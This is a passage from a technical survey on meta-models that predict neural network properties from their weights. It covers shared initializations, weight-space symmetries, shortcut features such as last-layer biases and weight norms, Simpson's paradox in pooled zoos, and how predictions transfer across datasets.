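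Horwitz and colleagues say that the populations differ in only one respect, but the related networks had both a shared start and an epoch of pretraining. Pretrained filters might make the later changes easier to read even without a common ancestor. The fixed-seed zoos do not have this problem because their shared starts are untrained, and their results also suggest that a shared start makes weights easier to read.

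Horwitz and colleagues then added networks from other trees to the training set and kept testing on the first tree:

| Trees in the training set | Training networks | Accuracy on the first tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 700 | 0.752 |
| 3 | 1,050 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 0.724 |

Adding networks from the same tree, by contrast, raised accuracy. A linear meta-model has a single coefficient for each weight position, so in a mixed zoo the same coefficient may have to fit an edge filter from one tree and a colour filter from another. A more flexible meta-model might not have this limitation, so the result is stronger evidence about linear rules than about mixed zoos in general.

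To address this, they train one expert per tree, plus a router that first identifies which tree a network belongs to. They argue that this is practical because, among about 250,000 models counted on the Hugging Face hub, 20 trees cover half of the models, and the 196 trees with at least 100 models each together cover over 70%. But the count includes only models with information about their pretraining. Undocumented models, for which a weight-reading tool would be most useful, may be distributed differently across trees. A newly released base model also starts a new tree, which has no expert until somebody collects labelled descendants.

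### Shared starts in neural fields

Neural fields allow a cleaner test. A neural field is a small network that stores one image or shape by mapping each coordinate to a value, such as the brightness at that point. A dataset of 60,000 images becomes 60,000 neural fields, and a meta-model classifies each image by reading the weights of its field.

Papa, Valperga and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Neural Field Representations*, fitted whole datasets of such fields, either with fresh random weights for every field or with one random draw that all the fields shared. They repeated this with different widths and training lengths, and averaged the accuracy of the meta-model over 110 datasets of fields:

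| Fields fitted to | Random starts | Shared start |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| ShapeNet (3D shapes) | 0.32 | 0.71 |

The shared starting network was not pretrained, so the gain comes from the common start alone. The meta-model was a graph network that respects permutation symmetry, so neuron order cannot explain the gap.

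When the fields share an initialization, a simple clustering algorithm that never sees the labels already groups them partly by class. This advantage depends on the fields staying close to one another. Papa and colleagues found that more training steps push them further apart, and they suggest that this spread makes classification harder. More steps also make each field a more faithful copy of its image, so the field that stores an image best is not always the best one for a meta-model to read.

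### What permutation methods fix and what they leave

A meta-model that respects permutation symmetry ignores the order of hidden neurons, but two randomly initialized networks differ in more than that order. The cosine similarity between two filters with 144 random weights each is typically within about 1/√144 ≈ 0.08 of zero. The best match among 16 candidates only reaches about 0.15, so no reordering of the filters can make one starting network resemble the other.

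Other symmetries remain as well. The fields of Papa and colleagues use sine activations, and because sin(−z) = −sin(z),

3·sin(2x + 0.5) = −3·sin(−2x − 0.5)

Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 32 such neurons has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) equivalent sign patterns, and a graph network built only for permutations treats them as different inputs. A shared start removes most of this variation too, since every field begins with the same signs.

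Permutation augmentation, which adds reordered copies of each network to the training set, helps but has similar limits. *Hyper-Representations* tested it on a toy zoo of 100-parameter networks that differ only in seed. The augmentation raised the R² for reconstructing unseen weights from 0.88 to 0.96 with a plain autoencoder, and from 0.49 to 0.73 with a version that also learned to match altered copies of the same network. On the MNIST zoos with one seed per recipe, however, the R² for reconstructing test weights was 0.73 with fixed seeds and only 0.37 with random seeds, despite the augmentation.

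Predicting accuracy was easier than rebuilding weights. A linear model using the learned codes of the same two zoos predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.90 for fixed seeds and 0.86 for random seeds. With raw weights as input, R² had dropped from 0.74 to −0.06. Random starts make accuracy harder to predict, but a meta-model with a suitable representation can still predict most of its variation.

Neither approach stops a meta-model from using layer statistics, which are the same for every ordering of the neurons. If a layer's variance happens to correlate with accuracy in a zoo, it does so in every permuted copy as well. Augmentation may even make a meta-model rely more on such a feature, because it makes position-dependent features less useful and leaves the variance unchanged.

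### The stamp of the initialization scheme

The spread of the starting weights usually depends on the size of the layer. Two especially common schemes are He (or Kaiming) initialization, which draws weights with variance 2/n_in, and Glorot (or Xavier) initialization, which uses 2/(n_in + n_out). In a convolutional layer, n_in is the number of input channels times the size of the filter grid, and n_out is the number of output channels times that same size.

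A layer with 3×3 filters, 16 input channels and 16 output channels has n_in = n_out = 16 × 9 = 144. He initialization therefore gives a variance of 2/144 ≈ 0.0139, and Glorot initialization gives 2/288 ≈ 0.0069. For the layer shapes of the Small CNN Zoo, the two schemes compare as follows:

| Layer | n_in | n_out | He variance | Glorot variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 9 | 144 | 0.222 | 0.013 | 17 |
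| Convolutions 2 and 3 | 144 | 144 | 0.0139 | 0.0069 | 2 |
| Dense | 16 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.077 | 1.6 |

The second convolution has 2,304 weights, so its measured variance fluctuates by only about 3% between draws. Before training, this variance alone is enough to tell the schemes apart without error. The gap between the schemes' variances is far wider in the first layer.

Suppose that He networks in some zoo are more accurate than Glorot networks. A meta-model can then learn that a variance near 0.007 in the second convolution means lower accuracy. But He networks with 32 input channels in that layer have a starting variance of 2/(32 × 9) = 2/288, the same as the Glorot value from before. The meta-model will therefore predict lower accuracy for them, as if they had used Glorot initialization.

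Whether this can happen after training depends on how the variance changes:

Var(W) = Var(W₀) + Var(Δ) + 2·Cov(W₀, Δ)

If the changes are uncorrelated with the starting values, the covariance is zero and training adds Var(Δ) to the weight variance under both schemes. The gap of 0.0069 stays the same, however large the average change is. Differences between networks in how far training moved them can hide the gap. If typical changes range from 0.01 to 0.03 across the zoo, training adds between 0.0001 and 0.0009 and the schemes remain separate. If they range from 0.03 to 0.12, it adds between 0.0009 and 0.0144. Glorot layers then end up with variances from 0.008 to 0.021 and He layers from 0.015 to 0.028, so the ranges overlap.

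Weight decay shrinks the variance gap between initialization schemes because it pulls every weight towards zero. Under plain SGD with learning rate η, weight decay λ and T steps, the part of each weight that comes from initialization shrinks by a factor of about e^(−ηλT), and its variance shrinks by the square of that factor. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and 20,000 steps, ηλT equals 1, and the gap falls from 0.0069 to about 0.0009. Layer variance therefore clearly indicates the scheme when the variance added by training differs between networks by much less than the remaining gap.

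The zoos in *Model Zoos* fit this account. Layer statistics predict which of four initialization methods a network used with 78% to 94% accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, USPS and STL-10, but only 50% to 59% on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where chance is 25% throughout. Accuracy is highest on STL-10 and USPS, which have only a few thousand training images each, so their networks probably received far fewer updates in 50 epochs. Fixing the seeds makes almost no difference to accuracy, as expected if the trace depends on the initialization distribution rather than the particular draw.

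### How long a start stays detectable

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) show in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that the random draw of a language model's starting weights affects its behaviour even before training. They fed random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded which token each model ranked first. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token ranked first for up to 10% of the sequences, although the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Changing the seed changed which token ranked first most often. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, where no token ranked first for more than 0.1% of the sequences.

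They trace the bias to the activation function, which is not symmetric around zero and so pushes the internal representations of all inputs in the same direction. The random weights determine that direction, and attention strengthens the effect by averaging over tokens.

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test of whether a trained model descends from a given starting network. The test feeds both models the same random inputs and finds the outputs that score lowest on average in both. For each of these outputs, it computes Kendall's τ between the two models across the inputs. The models count as related if these τ values are significantly higher than those from pure noise. All four models trained from scratch matched their own starting weights at the 1% level, and models with different seeds did not match.

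The trace is extremely faint. The average τ is about 0.006, which means the two models order 50.3% of input pairs the same way, compared with 50% for unrelated models. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone moves a single τ by about 0.007, so the test works only because it pools many outputs. In the conference version of their paper, Tong and colleagues (2026) call the biases weak. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that seeds can also leave recognisable differences in the text that models generate after training on identical data.

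None of these tests is a meta-model in the sense used here, since they compare outputs or texts and do not learn from weights. The baselines that Li and colleagues ran for comparison are more relevant to layer statistics. One of them compares the standard deviations of the attention weights, layer by layer. They took a model trained on web text and compared it with models trained further on children's stories or on source code:

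| Compared with the web-text model | Similarity of layer standard deviations | Cosine similarity of all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed, trained further on stories | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Different seed, trained on stories | 0.950 | 0.332 |
| Same seed, trained further on code | 0.489 | 0.585 |
| Different seed, trained on code | 0.445 | 0.301 |

Layer statistics are nearly the same for two models with different seeds, but they change a great deal in a single model after enough training on code. The weights keep more information about the particular starting point, since those of the related pair are still closer than those of the unrelated pair after training on code. All these models use the same initialization scheme, so the comparison doesn't show whether a He initialization could still be told apart from a Glorot one after that much training.

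### When sharing a start is legitimate

Whether a meta-model should rely on a shared start depends on who controls the networks it will read. Someone who stores images as neural fields chooses the starting weights and can use the same ones for every future image. The shared start is then part of the file format, and there is no reason to give up the accuracy it brings. Much the same is true for a company that checks fine-tuned copies of its own base model and for anyone who reads adapters made for one base checkpoint.

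An auditor who receives networks from strangers has no such guarantee. A rule that correctly describes how weights change from one W₀ can be meaningless for another, because the same weight position then belongs to a different neuron. If the auditor knows the base model, subtracting its weights removes the starting values, but the remaining changes still correspond to that base's neurons.

Horwitz and colleagues respond by training a separate expert for each family. This is sensible where a few families dominate, and their results for linear meta-models support it. *Hyper-Representations* uses learned codes to show that one meta-model can also work when every network has a new random start, at least for small networks trained on MNIST. But the starting weights all came from the same few schemes, so the result does not cover a network whose scheme was missing from the zoo.

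## Shortcut features: what they are and how to recognise them

A trace of the recipe in the weights, such as a layer variance that reveals the initialization scheme, is harmless by itself but can mislead a meta-model that uses it to predict something else. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many problems of deep learning are symptoms of one underlying problem, shortcut learning. For example, an image classifier may recognise an object by its background. A meta-model can similarly rely on patterns that come from how the zoo was put together.

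Shortcuts still have no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). Existing proposals agree that a shortcut is easy to learn and that relying on it is a mistake. For zoos, the mistake can be defined more exactly. A feature of the weights is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training zoo only through a generating factor that is associated with the label there, and if that association differs in the networks the meta-model will be used on. This definition involves two populations of networks, so examining one zoo is not enough to establish that a feature is a shortcut.

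### A toy case

Take a zoo of 1,000 networks, half trained with Adam and half with SGD, in which 90% of the Adam networks and 10% of the SGD networks are good. A meta-model that reads only the optimizer, and calls every Adam network good and every SGD network bad, is right about 450 networks of each kind, or 90% of the zoo. Its accuracy elsewhere depends entirely on how the optimizer relates to quality:

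accuracy = P(Adam) · P(good | Adam) + P(SGD) · P(bad | SGD)

| Population, half Adam and half SGD | Good among Adam | Good among SGD | Accuracy from the optimizer | Accuracy from a stable sign of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training zoo | 90% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Optimizer unrelated to quality | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Association reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% | 80% |

The last column adds a second feature, a real sign of quality that is right for 80% of good networks and 80% of bad ones, whatever the optimizer. In the training zoo, Adam multiplies the odds that a network is good by 9, while the real sign multiplies them by 4. An SGD network that shows the real sign has odds of 4 to 9, so it is still probably bad. Whenever the two features disagree, the best guess follows the optimizer, so the most accurate yes-or-no rule for this zoo ignores the real sign. Training on more networks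 from the same zoo would not change this.

If the real sign were right 95% of the time, it would multiply the odds by 19 and the best rule would follow it instead, but a trained meta-model might not. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a model can extract it, and describes deep networks that rely too much on the easier feature and too little on the more reliable one. The optimizer is easy to extract, since even layer statistics reveal it.

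A change in the mix of networks does not by itself make the optimizer a shortcut. If 90% of the new networks use SGD but each optimizer's success rate stays the same, the optimizer rule is still right 90% of the time. The rule would be equally accurate in a population trained only with Adam, but it would predict that every network is good, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

### High scores inside one zoo

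The suspicion that real meta-models do something like this comes partly from how well they score. Unterthiner and colleagues trained accuracy predictors on 15,000 networks from each of the four Small CNN Zoo collections and tested them on the rest. The R² values below come from gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees:

| Input to the predictor | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
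|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics (56 numbers) | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All weights and biases (4,970 numbers) | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Weights and biases of the last layer (170 numbers) | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Statistics of the first and last layers (28 numbers) | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Statistics of the last layer (14 numbers) | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
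| Statistics of the whole vector (7 numbers) | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Recipe alone | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Recipe with all weights and biases | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| Learning rate alone | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

Layer statistics predict accuracy very well here. The accuracies in the CIFAR10 collection have a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points, so an R² of 0.984 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 points. Simpler rules do much worse with the same input. For example, a linear model followed by a logistic curve reaches an R² of only 0.727 on CIFAR10, so a weighted sum of the layer statistics captures their relationship to accuracy poorly.

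The recipe alone also predicts accuracy well, with an R² between 0.92 and 0.94. This does not show that the meta-model reads the recipe from the weights and predicts the accuracy typical of that recipe, because the recipe's R² is a property of the zoo and does not depend on the meta-model. A meta-model that reconstructed each network from its weights and ran it on the test images would use no shortcut and would score an R² of 1, but the recipe's R² would be the same. The recipe shapes the weights and the weights determine the accuracy, so even perfect predictions of accuracy would agree closely with predictions from the recipe.

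The gap on CIFAR10 between 0.934 from the recipe and 0.984 from layer statistics also doesn't prove that layer statistics contain something the recipe does not. If every run uses the same seed, as *Hyper-Representations* (2021) says of this zoo, the recipe completely determines the accuracy, and 0.934 is only what one learning algorithm achieved with 15,000 examples. Layer statistics could simply be a more convenient description of the recipe. For instance, they may directly show the combined effect of learning rate and weight decay, which a predictor given the two settings separately has to learn.

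In the table, the learning rate alone predicts almost nothing, and Unterthiner and colleagues report similarly poor results for every other single setting. A meta-model that relied on the recipe would therefore have to recognise combinations of settings, which is more complicated than the toy case. Adding the recipe to the weights improves the prediction slightly on all four datasets, although Unterthiner and colleagues write that it does not. On CIFAR10 the unexplained share of the variance falls from 0.030 to 0.021, so the recipe contains some useful information that the predictor did not extract from the raw weights.

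A more direct test would compare networks that differ only in seed. The Small CNN Zoo has one seed per recipe, so it can't be used for this comparison, although metrics that control for the recipe can partly replace it. Kozyra and Bronstein say that anyone who uses such predictions to select models should first validate them on the intended task, whatever the score within a zoo.

### The last-layer biases

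Unterthiner and colleagues also looked for simple rules that might explain the scores. Automatic feature selection produced nothing clear, so they inspected the CIFAR10 collection by hand. Among the networks trained with Adam or RMSProp (a related optimizer), they found two well-separated groups, one that works well and one that performs close to chance. The largest bias in the last layer is below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in every other network in these groups. They claim no particular significance for this and leave the cause to future work.

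One plausible cause involves the way biases learn. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the last-layer bias of class j is

∂L/∂b_j = (average predicted probability of class j) − (share of class j in the training data)

All biases in this zoo start at zero. Suppose the last hidden layer of a failed network outputs only zeros, so that the biases alone determine the prediction. With ten equally common classes, the network predicts 0.1 for each class, which matches its true share, so the gradient is zero and the biases stay at zero. In a network that learns to distinguish images, the biases usually move away from zero.

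If this is right, the threshold of 0.1 is an artifact of how the zoo was made. The classes in SVHN are not equally common. The largest holds about 19% of the images, and Unterthiner and colleagues note that many failed networks there always predict it. Suppose the other nine classes hold 9% each. A network that has learned only these shares would have a bias for the largest class that is ln(0.19/0.09) ≈ 0.75 higher than the others. If the biases average zero, the largest one is about 0.67. A meta-model that applied the CIFAR10 threshold would classify this failed network as working.

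The starting values matter just as much. A common default initialisation draws each bias in a layer with 16 inputs uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25. The chance that all ten biases start below 0.1 is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so about 97% of untrained networks would pass as working.

Training, on the other hand, moves the biases away from their starting values. This movement should appear in other zoos too, although a meta-model can measure it only if given the starting values. But it is not a general property of accurate networks. Adding 1 to all ten last-layer biases raises every class score equally, so the predicted probabilities don't change, but the largest bias of most failed networks rises well over the threshold.

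### Training accuracy and weight norms

Training accuracy can also stand in for the label, test accuracy, and this shortcut doesn't depend on an arbitrary threshold. Unterthiner and colleagues observed no overfitting in the Small CNN Zoo, even in networks trained on only 10% of the images, probably because the networks are so small. Training and test accuracy are therefore almost equal, so a meta-model trained to predict test accuracy could predict training accuracy instead with little effect on its error in the zoo. When Unterthiner and colleagues applied such a meta-model to larger networks that do overfit, its predictions agreed somewhat better with training accuracy than with test accuracy, which they take as a hint of this shortcut.

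In some populations, the relation between training and test accuracy reverses. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, examined networks from a contest on predicting how well networks generalize. The organisers had trained 96 of these networks on CIFAR-10, in six groups, and 54 on SVHN, in four groups. Networks within a group have the same depth and differ mainly in training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay. In four of the six CIFAR-10 groups, networks with higher training accuracy tended to have lower test accuracy. In the deepest of these groups, a linear fit on training accuracy explains 78% of the variance in test accuracy, with a negative slope. A meta-model that had learned to read training accuracy from the weights and rank networks by it would put these networks in nearly the reverse order of their test accuracy.

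How well a network fits its training data is a symptom of training that predicts test accuracy well as long as networks fail mainly because they have not learned enough. It becomes a shortcut when a meta-model trained on a zoo of underfitted networks is applied to overfitted ones.

Weight norms, which measure the overall size of the weights, are harder to judge because several causes affect them. In the Small CNN Zoo, eight numbers, one norm for each layer's weights and one for its biases, predict accuracy with an R² between 0.960 and 0.983. Much of the variation in norms comes directly from the hyperparameters, and training adds further changes. Across the zoo, the strength of the weight regularization varies by a factor of a million (10⁻⁸ to 10⁻²), and the variance of the starting weights varies by a factor of 500.

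Suppose strong weight decay prevents these very small networks from learning. Small norms would then indicate poor accuracy. In a zoo of large networks that tend to overfit, strong weight decay could improve test accuracy, and small norms would indicate good networks. The norm would still reveal weight decay in both zoos, but a meta-model trained on one zoo and applied to the other would get the relationship between norm and accuracy backwards.

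The norm also fails as a general property because one can change it without changing what the network computes.

### Tests that leave the function unchanged

Test accuracy depends only on what a network outputs, so if two sets of weights θ and θ′ give the same output for every input, an accuracy predictor F should satisfy F(θ) = F(θ′). *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) makes this requirement precise. It shows that prediction needs strict equality, while a weaker condition is enough for meta-models that output new weights, which may take any equivalent form. This suggests testing a predictor by altering a network's weights without altering its function and checking whether the prediction changes. Any change must come from a feature that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

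Reordering the hidden neurons is one such alteration. ReLU networks allow another, because max(0, dz) = d · max(0, z) for every positive d. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by d and divide its outgoing weights by d, and the network will compute exactly what it did before. For example,

5 · max(0, 1 − x) = 0.5 · max(0, 10 − 10x)

The incoming weight changes from −1 to −10, the bias from 1 to 10 and the outgoing weight from 5 to 0.5. If d_j is the factor for neuron j and d_k the factor for neuron k in the layer below, the general rule is

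W_jk → (d_j / d_k) · W_jk and b_j → d_j · b_j

where the factors of the input and output neurons are fixed at 1.

Unterthiner and colleagues tried a simpler version and multiplied every parameter of a network by the same constant c. They justify it by saying that a ReLU network with parameters cW classifies every input exactly as the original does. This is only true if all biases are zero. To see what goes wrong, write the output of layer l as h_l = max(0, W_l h_{l−1} + b_l), multiply every weight matrix by c, and suppose that the layer below now outputs c^{l−1} h_{l−1}. The weights contribute another factor of c, so the bias must be multiplied by c^l to keep pace:

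max(0, cW_l · c^{l−1} h_{l−1} + c^l b_l) = c^l · h_l

With this correction, the class scores of a four-layer network all grow by c⁴ and the highest one remains the highest. (Networks with biases belong to a class that Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call quasi-homogeneous, in which different parameters need different powers of the scaling factor.)

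Without the correction, the classification can change. For example, a network with one hidden neuron might give class A the score max(0, x) and class B a constant score of 0.5, which is its bias. At x = 1, A scores 1 and the network chooses it. Multiplying every parameter by 0.1 reduces A's score to 0.01, because that score depends on the product of two weights, but reduces B's score only to 0.05, so the network chooses B. If the bias is multiplied by 0.1² instead, B scores 0.005 and the network still chooses A.

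The biases in the Small CNN Zoo start at zero but change during training, as the threshold of 0.1 shows, so the scaling test changes what many of the networks compute. About half of the networks use tanh instead of ReLU, and scaling changes what these compute whatever their biases are, because tanh(cz) is not c · tanh(z).

This changes how one should read the results, which come from the same predictor and the same 1,000 CIFAR10 networks as the shuffling test described earlier:

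| Every parameter multiplied by | Average change in predicted accuracy (scale 0 to 1) | Last-layer biases relative to the correct scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.135 | 1,000,000,000 times too large |
| 0.1 | 0.114 | 1,000 times too large |
| 2 | 0.040 | 8 times too small |
| 10 | 0.047 | 1,000 times too small |
| 100 | 0.047 | 1,000,000 times too small |

Unterthiner and colleagues conclude that the predictor is invariant to factors above 1 and sensitive to factors below 1. But a network whose last-layer biases are effectively a thousand times too large will usually give the same answer for every image. Its accuracy then falls to chance, so a good predictor should change its prediction. The results don't establish whether this one changed it for the right reason, because nobody measured the accuracy of the rescaled networks. The shuffling test has a similar flaw, since it scrambled the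 filters.

Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues (2024), in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks*, tested meta-models on rescaled networks. They separated the ReLU networks in the Small CNN Zoo from the tanh networks, then copied each ReLU network and reordered and rescaled the copy's neurons without changing its behaviour. They drew the scaling factors at random from between 1 and 10, and from wider ranges in further tests. They trained two meta-models on the unaltered networks: a graph meta-model that respects only permutations, and a new one whose predictions also stay the same under rescaling. The graph meta-model's Kendall's τ fell from 0.897 on unaltered networks to 0.794 with the mildest rescaling and 0.586 with a stronger one, which means the share of network pairs it ranked correctly fell from 95% to 90% and then 79%. The scale-invariant meta-model scored 0.922 on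 the unaltered networks and 0.920 on the rescaled ones. A meta-model that reads layer statistics also became much worse as the rescaling grew stronger.

Tanh neurons allow sign flips but no rescaling, so the copies of the tanh networks have the same weight magnitudes as the originals. On these copies, the graph meta-model's score fell only from 0.893 to 0.883. Its large loss on ReLU networks therefore probably comes from relying on weight magnitudes. Relying on them was not necessary for a good score within the zoo, since the scale-invariant meta-model did at least as well without them.

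A feature can fail such a test without misleading a meta-model in practice. Ordinary training rarely produces neurons with arbitrary scales, and weight size may be a reliable sign of quality among networks made in similar ways. Training on rescaled copies could make size less useful, but *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) reports that it may be difficult to design a set of random scaling factors that works well.

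Passing proves even less, because layer statistics pass every permutation test by construction and still reveal much of the training recipe. A network's outputs can also carry traces of its training, so even a meta-model that responded only to the function the network computes could use a shortcut. Both symmetries relate only networks of the same width, as *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out, so a meta-model can satisfy them perfectly and still make wrong predictions about a wider network.

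### When pooling reverses a correlation

So far, the misleading association has come from one factor within a zoo. A zoo that pools several kinds of network can mislead even when a feature relates to accuracy in the same way within each kind. Take six hypothetical networks:

| Depth | Weight norm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 90%, 91%, 92% |
| Deep | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 80%, 81%, 82% |

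At each depth, a larger norm goes with higher accuracy and the correlation is exactly 1. Across all six networks the correlation is −0.95, because the deep networks have larger norms and lower accuracy. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when someone combines them. The covariance between a feature x and accuracy y splits into a part within groups g and a part between them:

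Cov(x, y) = E[Cov(x, y | g)] + Cov(E[x | g], E[y | g])

When the groups are far apart, the second part determines the sign. A meta-model trained on the pooled zoo can then learn to associate large norms with poor performance, and rank every pair of equally deep networks in the wrong order.

Martin and Mahoney found this pattern in the SVHN networks from the contest. They computed two numbers from the weights of each network. The spectral norm measures how far a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and they average its logarithm over the layers. Alpha describes the shape of the spectrum instead. It comes from the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, whose density in the upper tail they model as proportional to λ^(−α), and they average the exponent α over the layers. A smaller alpha means that large eigenvalues are relatively common. Kendall's τ between each number and test accuracy, group by group, was:

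| SVHN group | Layers | Settings that vary | τ for spectral norm | τ for alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6xx | 7 | Batch size, dropout, weight decay | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 9xx | 10 | Dropout, weight decay | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10xx | 10 | Batch size, dropout, weight decay | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 2xx | 13 | Batch size, dropout, weight decay | 0.01 | −0.74 |

Within groups, better networks have a smaller alpha and a larger spectral norm, except that the spectral norm shows no trend in the 13-layer group. Both trends reversed when Martin and Mahoney pooled the four groups, though they show this only in plots and give no pooled τ. The CIFAR-10 networks had the same trends within groups, with τ from 0.41 to 0.73 for the spectral norm and from −0.10 to −0.55 for alpha, but pooling reversed neither. The groups are small, with at most six combinations of settings in 9xx, so the individual values are rough. For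 alpha, τ has the same sign in all ten groups, which is stronger evidence than the value in any one group.

Classical theory associates smaller norms with better generalization. The pooled SVHN networks appear to confirm this only because they mix networks of different depths. The result for alpha is perhaps more worrying for meta-models, because its correlation with accuracy reversed even though alpha does not change when neurons are reordered or a whole layer is multiplied by a constant. Building symmetries into a meta-model therefore does not protect it from this kind of error.

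Martin and Mahoney stress that statistics alone cannot determine which of the two trends is spurious. Someone choosing between a 7-layer and a 13-layer network may want the pooled trend, while someone tuning dropout at a fixed depth needs the trend within groups. They suggest combining the two numbers by weighting each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue, which removes the reversal in the SVHN collection. In the CIFAR-10 collection, however, the combined number is nearly useless within groups. Its τ is between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six groups and 0.70 in the sixth, the opposite sign to every SVHN group.

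## Property prediction on new datasets and new architectures

A shortcut does not harm a meta-model's predictions as long as it only reads networks like those in its training zoo. Several groups have applied trained meta-models to other zoos, with new image datasets, wider or deeper networks, or new pretrained parents. Scores nearly always fall, but by very different amounts, partly because a new zoo can differ from the training zoo in several ways.

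### Three ways a population can change

A population of networks is a joint distribution of weights W and labels y, which can be split in two ways:

p(W, y) = p(W) · p(y | W) = p(y) · p(W | y)

The distribution of network weights, p(W), can change while p(y | W), the distribution of the property given the weights, stays the same. Suppose a meta-model learns to predict CIFAR10 accuracy from networks with 16 filters per layer and is then tested on CIFAR10 networks with 64. Any given weight vector still has the same CIFAR10 accuracy, so a rule that was correct for all weights would still be correct. A learned rule may fail because its training did not determine its predictions for 64-filter networks.

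The mix of labels, p(y), can change while networks with a given accuracy look the same as before. Suppose half the networks in a zoo failed, at 10% accuracy, and half work, at 50%. If a network's layer statistics fit both groups equally well, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 30%. On a model hub where 90% of networks work, the best prediction from the same statistics is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46%. A meta-model trained on the first zoo still predicts 30% for these ambiguous networks, 16 points below the best prediction.

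The relation between a network's weights and its label changes when the label refers to a different task. A network trained on MNIST might recognise 95% of MNIST digits but only 20% of the house numbers in SVHN. Both accuracies come from the same weights, so a meta-model that receives only the weights cannot predict both.

Zoos normally label each network with its accuracy on its own dataset. Moving from a CIFAR10 zoo to an SVHN zoo therefore changes the filters, the spread of accuracies and the task that defines accuracy at the same time.

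### Why an offset ruins R² but not τ

These shifts often push all predictions up or down together. As the earlier example of a constant overestimate showed, this leaves the ranking, and therefore τ, unchanged but can make R² negative. If a meta-model predicts F = y + b + e, where b is the offset and e is an error that averages zero, then

R² = 1 − (b² + Var(e)) / Var(y)

If e = 0, τ is 1 for any offset b, but R² is negative when b exceeds the standard deviation of the accuracies.

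Stretching the predictions can also lower R² without changing the ranking. If the predictions are F = ȳ + a(y − ȳ) with a > 0, the ranking is perfect but R² = 1 − (a − 1)², which is negative when the predictions are more than twice as spread out as the true values.

A few labelled networks from the new zoo are enough to estimate and correct for b and a. Ranking errors are harder to correct, which is a good reason to report τ under shift.

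### The first measurements across zoos

Unterthiner and colleagues took the gradient-boosting predictors that read layer statistics and applied each one, without any adjustment, to all four collections of the Small CNN Zoo. The table gives τ between predicted and true test accuracy:

| Trained on | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
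| Fashion MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Within a dataset, τ is between 0.85 and 0.93. Across datasets it is between 0.60 and 0.80 and averages 0.71, so the predictors put about 85% of pairs of networks in the right order. Visual similarity between datasets doesn't explain the pattern well. The predictor trained on MNIST ranks CIFAR10 networks more accurately than Fashion MNIST networks, even though Fashion MNIST has the same image format as MNIST.

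All four collections share one architecture and draw their training recipes from the same ranges, so a meta-model that detects traces of a good recipe in the weights can do well on all of them. In the CIFAR10 collection, for example, networks trained with plain SGD are clearly worse than those trained with Adam or RMSProp. If the same holds on SVHN, detecting the optimizer helps there too. The experiment shows that some of what the meta-model learns on one dataset carries over to another, but it can't show whether that is a property of good networks or of good recipes.

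### How much of τ comes from failed networks

A high τ can also come from a very coarse distinction. This matters for the Small CNN Zoo, where many networks do no better than chance. Suppose a share f of a zoo failed and a meta-model separates failed from working networks perfectly. Pairs with one network from each group make up 2f(1 − f) of all pairs, and the meta-model orders all of them correctly. Over the whole zoo,

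τ = 2f(1 − f) + f² · τ_failed + (1 − f)² · τ_working

where the last two values are the τ within each group. If half the networks failed and the meta-model guesses within both groups, τ is still 0.5. (If all failed networks have exactly the same accuracy, the usual correction for ties raises this to about 0.58.)

Ranking among the usable networks could therefore be much weaker than an overall τ of 0.60 suggests. If half the networks failed and the failed ones are ranked in random order, τ among the working networks is only 0.40, which means 70% of pairs are in the right order. It is about 0.37 if 30% failed and about 0.52 if 10% failed.

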